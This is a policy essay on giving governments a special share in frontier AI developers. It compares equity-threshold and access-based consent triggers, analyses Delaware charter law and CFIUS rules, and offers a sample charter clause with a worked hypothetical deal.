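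At a young laboratory worth $50 million, the same 10 percent stake costs $5 million, and a wealthy individual who believes in the founders could cross the threshold by accident. A single threshold for every frontier developer would therefore catch much smaller investments in young laboratories than in large ones. That might be defensible if young laboratories were the main worry, since they are more likely to trade secrets for cash, but the threshold would still miss an investor that buys 1 percent and asks for the secrets.

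Whether an investor crosses a threshold also depends on which shares the charter counts. After its listing, Anthropic had 13.2 billion shares outstanding. Cape Fear Advisors count 18.1 billion by including shares that employees, noteholders and others may receive. Google's 1.77 billion shares are 13.4 percent of the first total and 9.8 percent of the second. If a charter said only "10 percent of the company," Google's lawyers could argue that Google had never crossed the threshold.

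New shares can take an investor below a threshold without reducing its rights. Suppose a company has 100 shares and one investor owns 12 of them, with a right to send an observer to board meetings. The company then issues 35 new shares to other people:

12 ÷ (100 + 35) = 8.9 percent

The investor now holds less than 10 percent, but its observer still attends the meetings and reads the same papers. If the threshold is the only trigger, the investor can also negotiate for technical briefings without asking the government. It could even buy more equity and raise its stake to 9.6 percent.

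Funding rounds have diluted Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which Microsoft put at 32.5 percent before the effect of recent rounds and 27 percent after it. If OpenAI issued new shares to other investors equal to 8 percent of the existing total, Microsoft's stake would fall to 25 percent, but its license to the models would be as valuable as before.

An investor's percentage stake can also rise when a company buys back shares from others. If the index fund held 9.5 of a company's 100 shares, and the company bought back 8 shares from other holders, the fund would own 9.5 of 92, or 10.3 percent. It would have crossed the 10 percent threshold without buying anything or learning anything new. A drafter would have to decide whether that needs consent, and what the fund should do if the government refused.

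### Why count shares at all

Percentages are still much easier to check than access. Before signing anything, an investor can work out whether it will need consent. If the two sides disagree, a court needs only the shareholder register and the charter's definition of which shares to count. That definition would also settle the argument about Google's 9.8 percent.

Percentages are less visible to the public. In June 2026, when Anthropic was still private, Fortune (2026) could only report estimates that Amazon's stake was in the mid-to-high teens, because Amazon didn't disclose the figure. A stock market listing only partly solves this, because US securities rules make investors report stakes of more than 5 percent in a class of voting shares, but not in non-voting classes such as Class N. A government with a special share could ask the developer directly, so the missing figures matter less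 to it than to journalists.

Equity thresholds can also catch a buyer that an access-based trigger can miss, one who takes a large stake without asking for access. Suppose a fund buys 24 percent of a developer that gives each share one vote, and doesn't ask for briefings, a board observer or a right to be consulted. The access test doesn't cover the purchase, but if many small shareholders never vote, 24 percent may be enough to decide who sits on the board.

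The access-based trigger would require the fund to get consent as soon as it seeks a board seat. That may be too late, because a fund that can already decide board elections may not need to negotiate for a seat. CFIUS can then fall back on its older control test, but a special share that copied only the access test would have no fallback.

The danger of a takeover depends on the company. At Anthropic, nobody can gain control by collecting votes, because of the founders' share and the trust. An equity threshold there would mainly measure economic weight. Economic weight matters, since a holder with 14.6 percent can depress the share price by selling and can refuse to put in more money. But a creditor or a supplier can apply the same pressure. Rijo reports, for example, that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

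Investors can also stay just below any fixed threshold. Amazon's 12 percent cap shows that a large investor can hold its stake to a precise figure for years, whatever its reasons. If the charter set the threshold at 10 percent, a cautious investor would stop at 9.9 percent. Three friendly investors might each stop there and act together. The charter could count their stakes together, but officials would then have to prove that the three had an understanding, and the threshold would no longer be easy to check.

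Voting power can also change hands without a transfer of shares. Anthropic's filings include two irrevocable proxies, documents that let its chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote the shares of two charities. A register of owners would list only the charities for those shares, with no sign that Amodei votes them.

### Why look at access

The case for an access-based trigger is that it applies to what the government is worried about. An official who knew only that Microsoft holds a 27 percent stake in OpenAI couldn't guess that it has rights to OpenAI's weights and, under the 2025 agreement, to its confidential research methods. Microsoft's account of the agreement doesn't tie these rights to the size of its stake. If Microsoft sold nine-tenths of its shares, it would drop below both thresholds but could presumably keep the license.

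The government may never see the side letters (private side agreements) that give investors such rights. The FTC had to issue legal orders to learn the terms of the industry's three best-known partnerships. Anthropic published an investors' rights agreement and several financing contracts when it filed for its listing, but it blacked out large parts of the commercial terms, including the revenue targets behind Google's funding and the amounts of computing capacity behind Amazon's. Securities rules, which weren't written to help a government learn who can see a model, allow this when the information is confidential and not material to people buying the shares.

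A special share would put the government in a better position than the FTC or CFIUS because its holder deals with one company, which has signed every agreement that gives an investor access to its information. If the charter makes unapproved rights void, as U.S. Steel's does with unapproved acts, the investor has its own reason to make sure the government sees the side letter, since an observer seat that the company can cancel at any time isn't worth much.

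This reply works well for lasting rights but badly for information, because a court cannot make an investor unlearn it. An investor that expects to learn everything useful within three months may not care whether its contract would survive a lawsuit after that.

Another objection is that the trigger will cover routine advice, which can count as involvement under FIRRMA. Index funds regularly tell companies how they think a board should work. Chipmakers help their customers run software efficiently, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were among the buyers of Anthropic shares in November. If each conversation needed consent, engineers would stop having them or, more likely, have them without reporting them.

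The existing rule already excludes the index fund's advice on how many independent directors the company needs, because that advice doesn't concern the protected technology. The chipmakers are a harder case, because advice on how to spread a training run across thousands of chips concerns the development of a model, and they have to know something about the run to give it. The trigger would correctly flag that relationship, since technical information passes between the two companies. But it is doubtful that the government should spend time on it, particularly when the chipmaker would give the same advice to a customer in which it owned no shares.

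Critics can also object that a vague trigger gives officials too much discretion. Two lawyers could disagree about whether a contract's quarterly call on "research progress" conveys technical information, and a hostile official could use that doubt to hold up a funding round. Part of this complaint applies to any veto, since even under the fairly precise triggers in the U.S. Steel charter, the president can refuse for any reason.

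But an unclear trigger also gives the government discretion over whether a company has to ask permission at all. A company that fears the consequences may ask permission for everything, which gives the government more influence than the charter was meant to allow. The CMA spent 15 months reviewing the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI, which suggests that this worry is serious even when officials are competent and act in good faith. Part of the delay came from how broad the CMA's question was, since "material influence" could cover almost anything in the relationship. FIRRMA's test for board positions is much narrower and nearly as easy to apply as a percentage threshold.

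In the seven cases, the access-based trigger produces a sensible result wherever the facts are known, except for the cloud partner. The equity thresholds produce a result even when very little is known, but it is wrong for the chip company and may be right only by luck for Amazon and Google, which have both large stakes and close working relationships with the developer. A threshold does not cover MGX, while an access-based trigger at least requires someone to find out what the fund can see.

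### What both triggers miss

Some of the most direct ways to get a developer's technology involve no investment at all:

- **Licenses and hosting.** A company can pay for a copy of the weights, or store them as a cloud provider, without owning a share.
- **Departing staff.** Microsoft got most of Inflection's team by hiring it. At Anthropic, Rijo reports, employees who join a competitor lose a special class of voting stock, but they take what they know with them.
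- **Copying through outputs.** A rival that wants to distill a model needs a customer account, not a stake.
- **Informal access.** An investor's scientist may be an old friend of the developer's head of research and hear about failed experiments over dinner. No register records that, and neither does any side letter.

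## How could an access trigger be written into a special share?

A developer's charter could bar the company from giving an investor certain rights or information unless the holder of a special share agrees. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, appears to allow such a clause. Detecting breaches and stopping officials from using the veto for other purposes would be harder than writing the clause. The design below illustrates how the clause could work for a developer incorporated in Delaware, though no statute provides for it.

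### What a charter cannot copy from CFIUS

A statute gives CFIUS the power to fine investors, issue subpoenas, draw on classified intelligence and refer a deal to the president. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* (2026), an unsigned comment in the Harvard Law Review, explains that courts cannot review the president's finding that a deal threatens national security. Courts can still hear constitutional claims. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government must notify an affected company of the government's action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

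The holder of a special share would have only the rights in the charter and any accompanying agreement, so it could not fine anyone. If the company ignored the veto, the government would have to discover the breach and then go to court like any other shareholder. Shareholders can often inspect a company's books and records, but that is a slow way to learn that an investor's engineers attend a monthly briefing. The charter therefore needs to include a duty to report such access.

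The U.S. Steel share is an imperfect model because a statute backs it. The White House's June 2025 order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, allows the takeover only while the companies comply with the security agreement. If they broke the agreement, Nippon Steel could lose its permission to own U.S. Steel. An American developer that simply gave the government a share would not face that threat. Even in U.S. Steel's case, Sarah Bauerle Danzman, cited in the Harvard comment, considers the government's enforcement options relatively weak.

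Unlike CFIUS, a charter can also cover American investors and deals in which nobody buys shares. A company writing its own charter has no reason to copy FIRRMA's limit to equity investments.

### What Delaware law allows

Under the Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*, a company can create a class of stock with special rights, even a class of one share, if its charter sets out those rights. The rights can depend on outside facts, including a decision by "any person or body", as long as the charter makes clear how those facts affect them. A charter could, for example, protect the models that an outside testing institute ranks most capable each year, without a new shareholder vote every time the ranking changes.

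The veto belongs in the charter because Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company's business except where the charter or the statute provides otherwise. Moelis & Company, an investment bank, instead signed an agreement that required its founder's approval for 18 kinds of decisions. In 2024 a judge of the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate cases, ruled that these approval requirements took too much power from the board and were void. The state supreme court reversed the ruling in January 2026. Jones Day (2026) reports that the court found the challenge too late because the terms were at most voidable. Moelis could have put the same terms in its charter.

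Laster (2026), a judge of the Court of Chancery, has since read the supreme court's decision as allowing charters to grant vetoes over even very detailed decisions, with no core area of board power off limits (*Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*). He infers much of this from arguments that the supreme court did not adopt, so a later case could narrow his reading.

The vetoes in these cases covered money and management. Goosehead, an insurance company, needed its founders' group's approval to issue more than $50 million in shares or hire a finance chief. Moelis needed approval to issue shares carrying at least 3 percent of the votes. Neither list includes access to information, though Moelis's veto over material contracts could have covered some technical partnerships. A veto over technical briefings would be new, but it would interfere with the board less than a veto over hiring the finance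 chief.

The company could also grant the veto by contract. A 2024 Delaware law lets a company promise a shareholder not to take specified actions without someone's approval (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2024), but the promise can't be enforced where it conflicts with the charter (Delaware General Assembly, *DE SB313*). The charter is therefore the safer place for the veto itself. But the charter is public, so a contract could hold details that should stay private, such as which data centers store the weights.

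A charter can restrict share sales by requiring the holders of a particular class to approve a buyer, and it can cap how much anyone may own. Under the Delaware statute, as published by FindLaw, a restriction doesn't bind shares issued before the company adopted it unless their holders agreed to it or voted for it. The statute also requires the company to note the restriction conspicuously on the share certificate or in a notice to the holder. Otherwise, it binds only people who actually know about it. The law firm Shearman describes a 2017 case, *Henry v. Phixios Holdings*, in which a company could not revoke a man's shares because of this rule. If a restriction is valid, a buyer who violates it gets no title to the shares, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 202*.

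These limits make it difficult to add an equity threshold to a company that is already listed, such as Anthropic, because existing holders who don't vote for it aren't bound by it. An access-based trigger largely avoids the problem because it restricts only the access the company may give investors. An investor that bought 3 percent years ago could keep or sell its shares as before, but the company would need consent to start briefing it. Briefings the company had already promised are harder to restrict, because changing the charter doesn't cancel existing contracts. The company would have to list those promises when it issued the special share and try to renegotiate the risky ones.

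The Delaware Code lets a company amend its charter to change the special rights of its shares, so the other shareholders could try to remove the government's veto. The holders of a class get a separate vote on some amendments that would harm them. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, the Delaware courts held that this protection covers the powers, preferences and special rights that the charter gives the class. The drafter should therefore write the veto as a right of the government's share and not as a general rule of the company. A merger can also change a charter. The U.S. Steel charter, as reprinted by Techdirt, deals with this by barring the listed acts whether the company does them directly or "by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise".

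### Void or merely voidable

It is unclear whether Delaware courts would treat an act without consent as void from the outset, as the U.S. Steel charter provides.

A void act never takes effect, no matter how late the challenge comes. A voidable act stands until a court annuls it, and the court may refuse to do so if the challenger waited too long. In the Moelis case, the supreme court treated an act as voidable if the company could have achieved the same result lawfully. A developer that promises an investor briefings without consent could have made the same promise lawfully by asking first, so the promise looks voidable. But the same opinion, as Laster quotes it, treats acts "specifically prohibited by the corporation's charter" as void. The two passages suggest different answers, and Laster did not need to reconcile them.

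The drafter should plan for the weaker result, in which the government would need to learn of a breach early and sue promptly. The charter should also require every investment agreement to state that access rights begin only when the government consents. An investor that signs such an agreement can't later claim it was entitled to the briefings.

### Choices for the drafter

The trigger should cover American investors as well as foreign ones. An American investor can copy training methods, lose model weights to hackers or manage money for a foreign state. If the trigger covers everyone, the developer also doesn't have to trace the nationality of each investor's owners. Consent under the charter would not exempt a foreign investor from CFIUS review.

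The charter should name the assets it protects instead of relying on export control lists. As the asset-by-asset test showed, most of a frontier developer's secrets currently fall outside CFIUS's definition of technical information. The list should be exhaustive, because a company needs to know when it has to ask permission. CFIUS's regulations are more open-ended, which gives the agency flexibility. The Treasury Department's 2020 rule explains that "including" in them means "including without limitation". The charter can also drop the requirement that the information be "necessary" to make a technology, which caused most of the difficult cases.

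The trigger should cover both access rights and actual access, but with different duties. The company should need consent before it gives access deliberately, for example by signing a side letter. It can't ask for consent before an accident, such as an engineer adding the wrong person to a shared folder, so in those cases it should have to stop the access and report it. If accidental access also needed prior consent, every mistake would break the charter, and staff would have a reason to hide their mistakes.

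An access trigger needs an exception that drafters can easily overlook, for employees who see protected information as part of their work. Most people who work at an AI laboratory own some of its shares, and many of them see the training code every day. Without the exception, a clause that applied to any shareholder with access to protected information would require the government's consent for many of the laboratory's engineers.

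An investor should need the government's consent to take a board or observer seat, even if it expects to learn nothing technical. This will add little work, because such seats are rare and easy to check. The government can consent on condition that the observer leaves the room and receives no papers when the board discusses protected assets.

Each new right should need consent, even if the investor's stake hasn't changed. CFIUS dates a deal that closes in stages from the first day the investor receives shares or rights that make the deal reviewable. A charter can use the same idea to help the company by letting the investor buy its shares immediately and receive access once consent is given, provided the size of the stake doesn't itself need consent.

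A separate percentage trigger can cover a buyer who takes a large stake without asking for any access. The sample clause below sets it at 20 percent of the votes, which excludes index funds but covers the 24 percent buyer who might decide board elections. It counts votes because this trigger is meant to cover control. It applies only when someone acquires shares, so a company buyback that raises a passive holder's percentage doesn't trigger it.

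Most passive funds need no exemption from an access-based trigger, because they receive nothing on the list. But a fund that receives an observer seat may have dozens of investors of its own. eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds* offers a template for exempting them. The fund's manager must ask for consent, but its investors need not, provided that the manager makes the decisions and passes on no technical information. The charter can leave out the condition that the manager be American. It should also exempt ordinary financial reports and customers' normal use of an AI model.

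Model weights need stricter treatment than anything else on the list. The sample clause requires consent before anyone outside the company takes custody of them, whether or not that person owns shares. It therefore covers the cloud partner, which escaped both triggers. Ordinary hosting contracts would also need consent, so the developer and the government should agree on a first list of approved hosts when the company issues the share.

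To protect the company from slow officials, the charter can set a deadline after which the government's silence counts as consent. That is reasonable for an observer seat but dangerous for model weights, because a government shutdown like the one in 2025 could outlast the deadline. Under the sample clause, silence therefore never counts as consent to hand over weights.

The Goosehead settlement suggests one more exception. It lets the board act without the founders' approval if the directors reasonably decide that their duties to the company require it, normally after giving the founders notice and a hearing. A government veto shouldn't have an exception that broad, because the directors of a laboratory about to run out of cash might conclude that their duties required them to sell its secrets. A narrow exception for emergencies, such as moving weights out of a data center under attack, would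 be enough.

### A sample clause

The "Holder" is the public office that exercises the rights of the special share. An "Investor" is anyone who owns shares or has agreed to buy them, together with their affiliates.

1. "Protected Assets" are unpublished model weights, training code, unpublished training methods and results, full records of dangerous-capability tests, and security plans for the systems that hold any of these.
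2. The Company shall not do any of the following without the Holder's written consent:
   - (a) let anyone outside the Company hold or copy unpublished model weights;
   - (b) give an Investor access to any other Protected Asset, or a right to such access;
   - (c) give an Investor a board or observer seat, a right to nominate a director, or a right to be consulted on the development, storage, protection or release of a Protected Asset.
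3. No person or group may acquire shares that take it above 20 percent of the votes without the Holder's written consent.
4. Paragraph 2 does not cover employees doing their jobs, financial information or customers' ordinary use of a model. It does not cover people who invest through a fund if the manager makes all the fund's decisions and gives them no Protected Asset. In an emergency, the Company may move weights to protect them and must tell the Holder within 24 hours.
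5. The Company shall send the Holder the proposed terms, including side agreements, but not the Protected Asset itself. The Holder has 20 business days to answer and may extend this period once, by another 20. If it does not answer in time, it consents, except under paragraph 2(a).
6. The Holder may refuse or attach conditions only if the proposal creates a specific risk that someone will steal, leak or misuse a Protected Asset. It must hear the Company, give written reasons and choose the least restrictive measure that deals with the risk. A refusal or condition that does not meet this paragraph has no effect.
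7. A right that the Company grants without consent has no effect. If the Company discovers unapproved access, it shall stop the access at once, tell the Holder within five business days and require the recipient to return or delete what it received. Each year the chief executive shall give the Holder a certified list of all outside parties with access to Protected Assets.
8. The Company shall not avoid this article through a subsidiary, amendment, merger or any other means. The article expires after seven years unless the Company and the Holder renew it.

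A real charter would need longer definitions, especially of "affiliates" and "group".

### One deal under the clause

Suppose Harbor, an American data-center company, offers $600 million for 3 percent of Alder, an invented developer worth $20 billion. Harbor also asks for an observer at board meetings and a quarterly briefing from Alder's research staff. CFIUS can't review the deal because Harbor isn't foreign, and the stake is too small to meet a 10 percent threshold.

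The companies sign on Monday, March 1, 2027. Harbor pays and receives its shares the same day, since a 3 percent stake doesn't need consent. Its observer seat and briefings have to wait. Alder sends the Holder the shareholder agreement and the side letter on briefings, but no research. The Holder has until March 29 to answer.

The side letter promises briefings on "research progress", which could mean almost anything. The Holder asks for an outline, and Alder explains that the briefings will cover test scores, future computing needs and lessons from failed training runs. Harbor also rents computers to two of Alder's rivals, and the same Harbor engineers would attend the briefings and work with those rivals. After hearing Alder, the Holder makes these decisions:

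- Harbor may have its observer, who must leave when the board discusses Protected Assets and may not see the papers on them.
- The briefings may cover test scores and computing needs.
- They may not cover the failed training runs.

Harbor keeps its shares and Alder keeps the $600 million. If Harbor mainly wanted the failed runs, it could have negotiated a right to sell its shares back if the Holder refused.

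Eighteen months later, Harbor asks to host Alder's newest model on its own servers so that customers get faster answers. Harbor's stake is still 3 percent, but Alder must send a new notice because Harbor would hold the weights, and the Holder's silence would not count as consent. The Holder extends the deadline once and has an outside firm inspect Harbor's security. It then consents on condition that Alder alone controls the encryption keys, that Harbor's staff cannot copy the weights, and that Harbor deletes them when the contract ends. If Harbor had failed the inspection and been unable to fix the problems, the Holder could have refused.

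Suppose nobody tells the Holder about the hosting. An Alder executive signs a side letter, and engineers copy the weights to Harbor's servers. Under the clause, Harbor has no right to the weights, and Alder can take them back if it changes its mind. But the clause does nothing by itself while both companies are content with the arrangement.

The Holder may learn of the arrangement from the annual list, if the chief executive completes it honestly, or from an employee who reports it. It can then ask the Court of Chancery to order Alder to end the hosting and to demand that Harbor delete the weights. If the court treats the side letter as voidable, the companies may argue that the Holder waited too long, though this argument should be weak because they hid the deal from the Holder. Nobody pays a fine, and because Harbor's staff may have copied the weights by then, a court order can't prove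 that no copy remains.

A drafter can make concealment more expensive. Delaware law allows a company to issue shares that it can buy back at a preset price when a specified event occurs. Alder could have sold such shares to Harbor, with the right to buy them back at the original price if a court found that Harbor had knowingly accepted unapproved access. If Harbor's stake had risen from $600 million to $900 million, the buyback would cost it $300 million. This works only for a separate class of shares sold privately, because shares that trade on an exchange have to be interchangeable.

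### Slower fundraising

Even a well-designed veto doesn't help a company that runs out of money while it waits for consent. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, reported lawyers' warnings that the U.S. Steel share could scare foreign investors away from American deals. The Harvard comment generally supports that share but accepts that the prospect of continuing government involvement may deter a low-risk acquisition.

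The best safeguard is to separate payment from access. Under the sample clause, most investors can pay on the day they sign and have to wait only for their special rights. The 20-day deadline also seems realistic, since Japan clears the average notification in under 10 days.

This won't help when the access is the reason for the investment. A chip company that values briefings more than shares will not pay until it knows it will get the briefings, and it may offer less because it has to wait. Large purchases of voting shares can't close early either. Also, only developers that had issued a special share would bear the burden, so an investor in a hurry could go to a rival that hadn't. A law that applied the same clause to every frontier developer would remove that disadvantage, but Congress would have to pass it.

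### Leverage for unrelated aims

An official who can delay a funding round can ask for something in return for approving it, such as a data center in a particular state or a lower price on a government contract. The Harvard comment describes flexibility as an advantage of special shares because the company can try to persuade the government not to use its veto, but those talks also give an official a chance to make such demands.

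Existing law offers limited protection against the government using national security as a pretext. In FIRRMA, Congress stated that CFIUS should not consider issues of national interest "absent a national security nexus". But this is only a statement of Congress's view, and the Treasury Department declined to define national security when a commenter pointed out that its rules did not. Since courts can't review the president's finding of a threat, a company has little chance of proving that the real motive was something else.

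The sample clause is stricter because the Holder can refuse only over a specific risk to a listed asset and must explain that risk in writing. Unlike the U.S. Steel charter, the clause gives the veto to an office rather than a named person. The office would be more independent if its head had a fixed term. The seven-year limit responds to Klaassen's complaint that the government's recent stakes in companies have no exit strategy.

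The clause's most useful safeguard is that an improper refusal has no effect. If the company believes a refusal was improper, it can go ahead, and the government then has to persuade a court to stop it. A right to challenge the Holder in court might give the company little protection, because a company generally can't sue the federal government unless Congress has allowed that kind of suit.

Few companies would take that risk. An official with a bad motive can usually find a respectable reason, since almost every investor has some weakness in its security. A frontier developer may also depend on the same government for contracts, export licenses and early approval of its models, so it may prefer to build the data center where the official wants it.

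### Secrets in the government's hands

The Holder would receive the terms of every sensitive investment and, once a year, a list of everyone who has access to the developer's most valuable assets. A foreign intelligence service would want that list, and officials elsewhere in the government who buy AI systems or regulate the developer's rivals might want it too.

The clause limits the danger by requiring the company to describe the access without handing over the asset itself. In the Harbor case, the Holder learned that the briefings would cover failed training runs, but not what had failed. The Holder could also read side letters at the developer's offices, but could not take copies. Unlike the U.S. Steel share, this one gives the government no board seat or board papers.

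Confidentiality would still be weaker than at CFIUS, because CFIUS's duty to keep filings secret wouldn't automatically cover documents the government received as a shareholder. Members of the public could request those documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts trade secrets, but the company would depend on officials and courts to apply the exemption. Congress could extend CFIUS's confidentiality rule to special shares, or the share agreement could promise similar treatment as far as the law allows.

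Some decisions also need more than an outline, which may not show whether "lessons from failed training runs" would save a rival two weeks or two years. An official who knows enough about AI to judge this probably used to work for a developer and may later work for one again. Security clearances and limits on changing jobs would reduce the risk that the official passes on what the developer reveals, but would also make qualified officials harder to hire.
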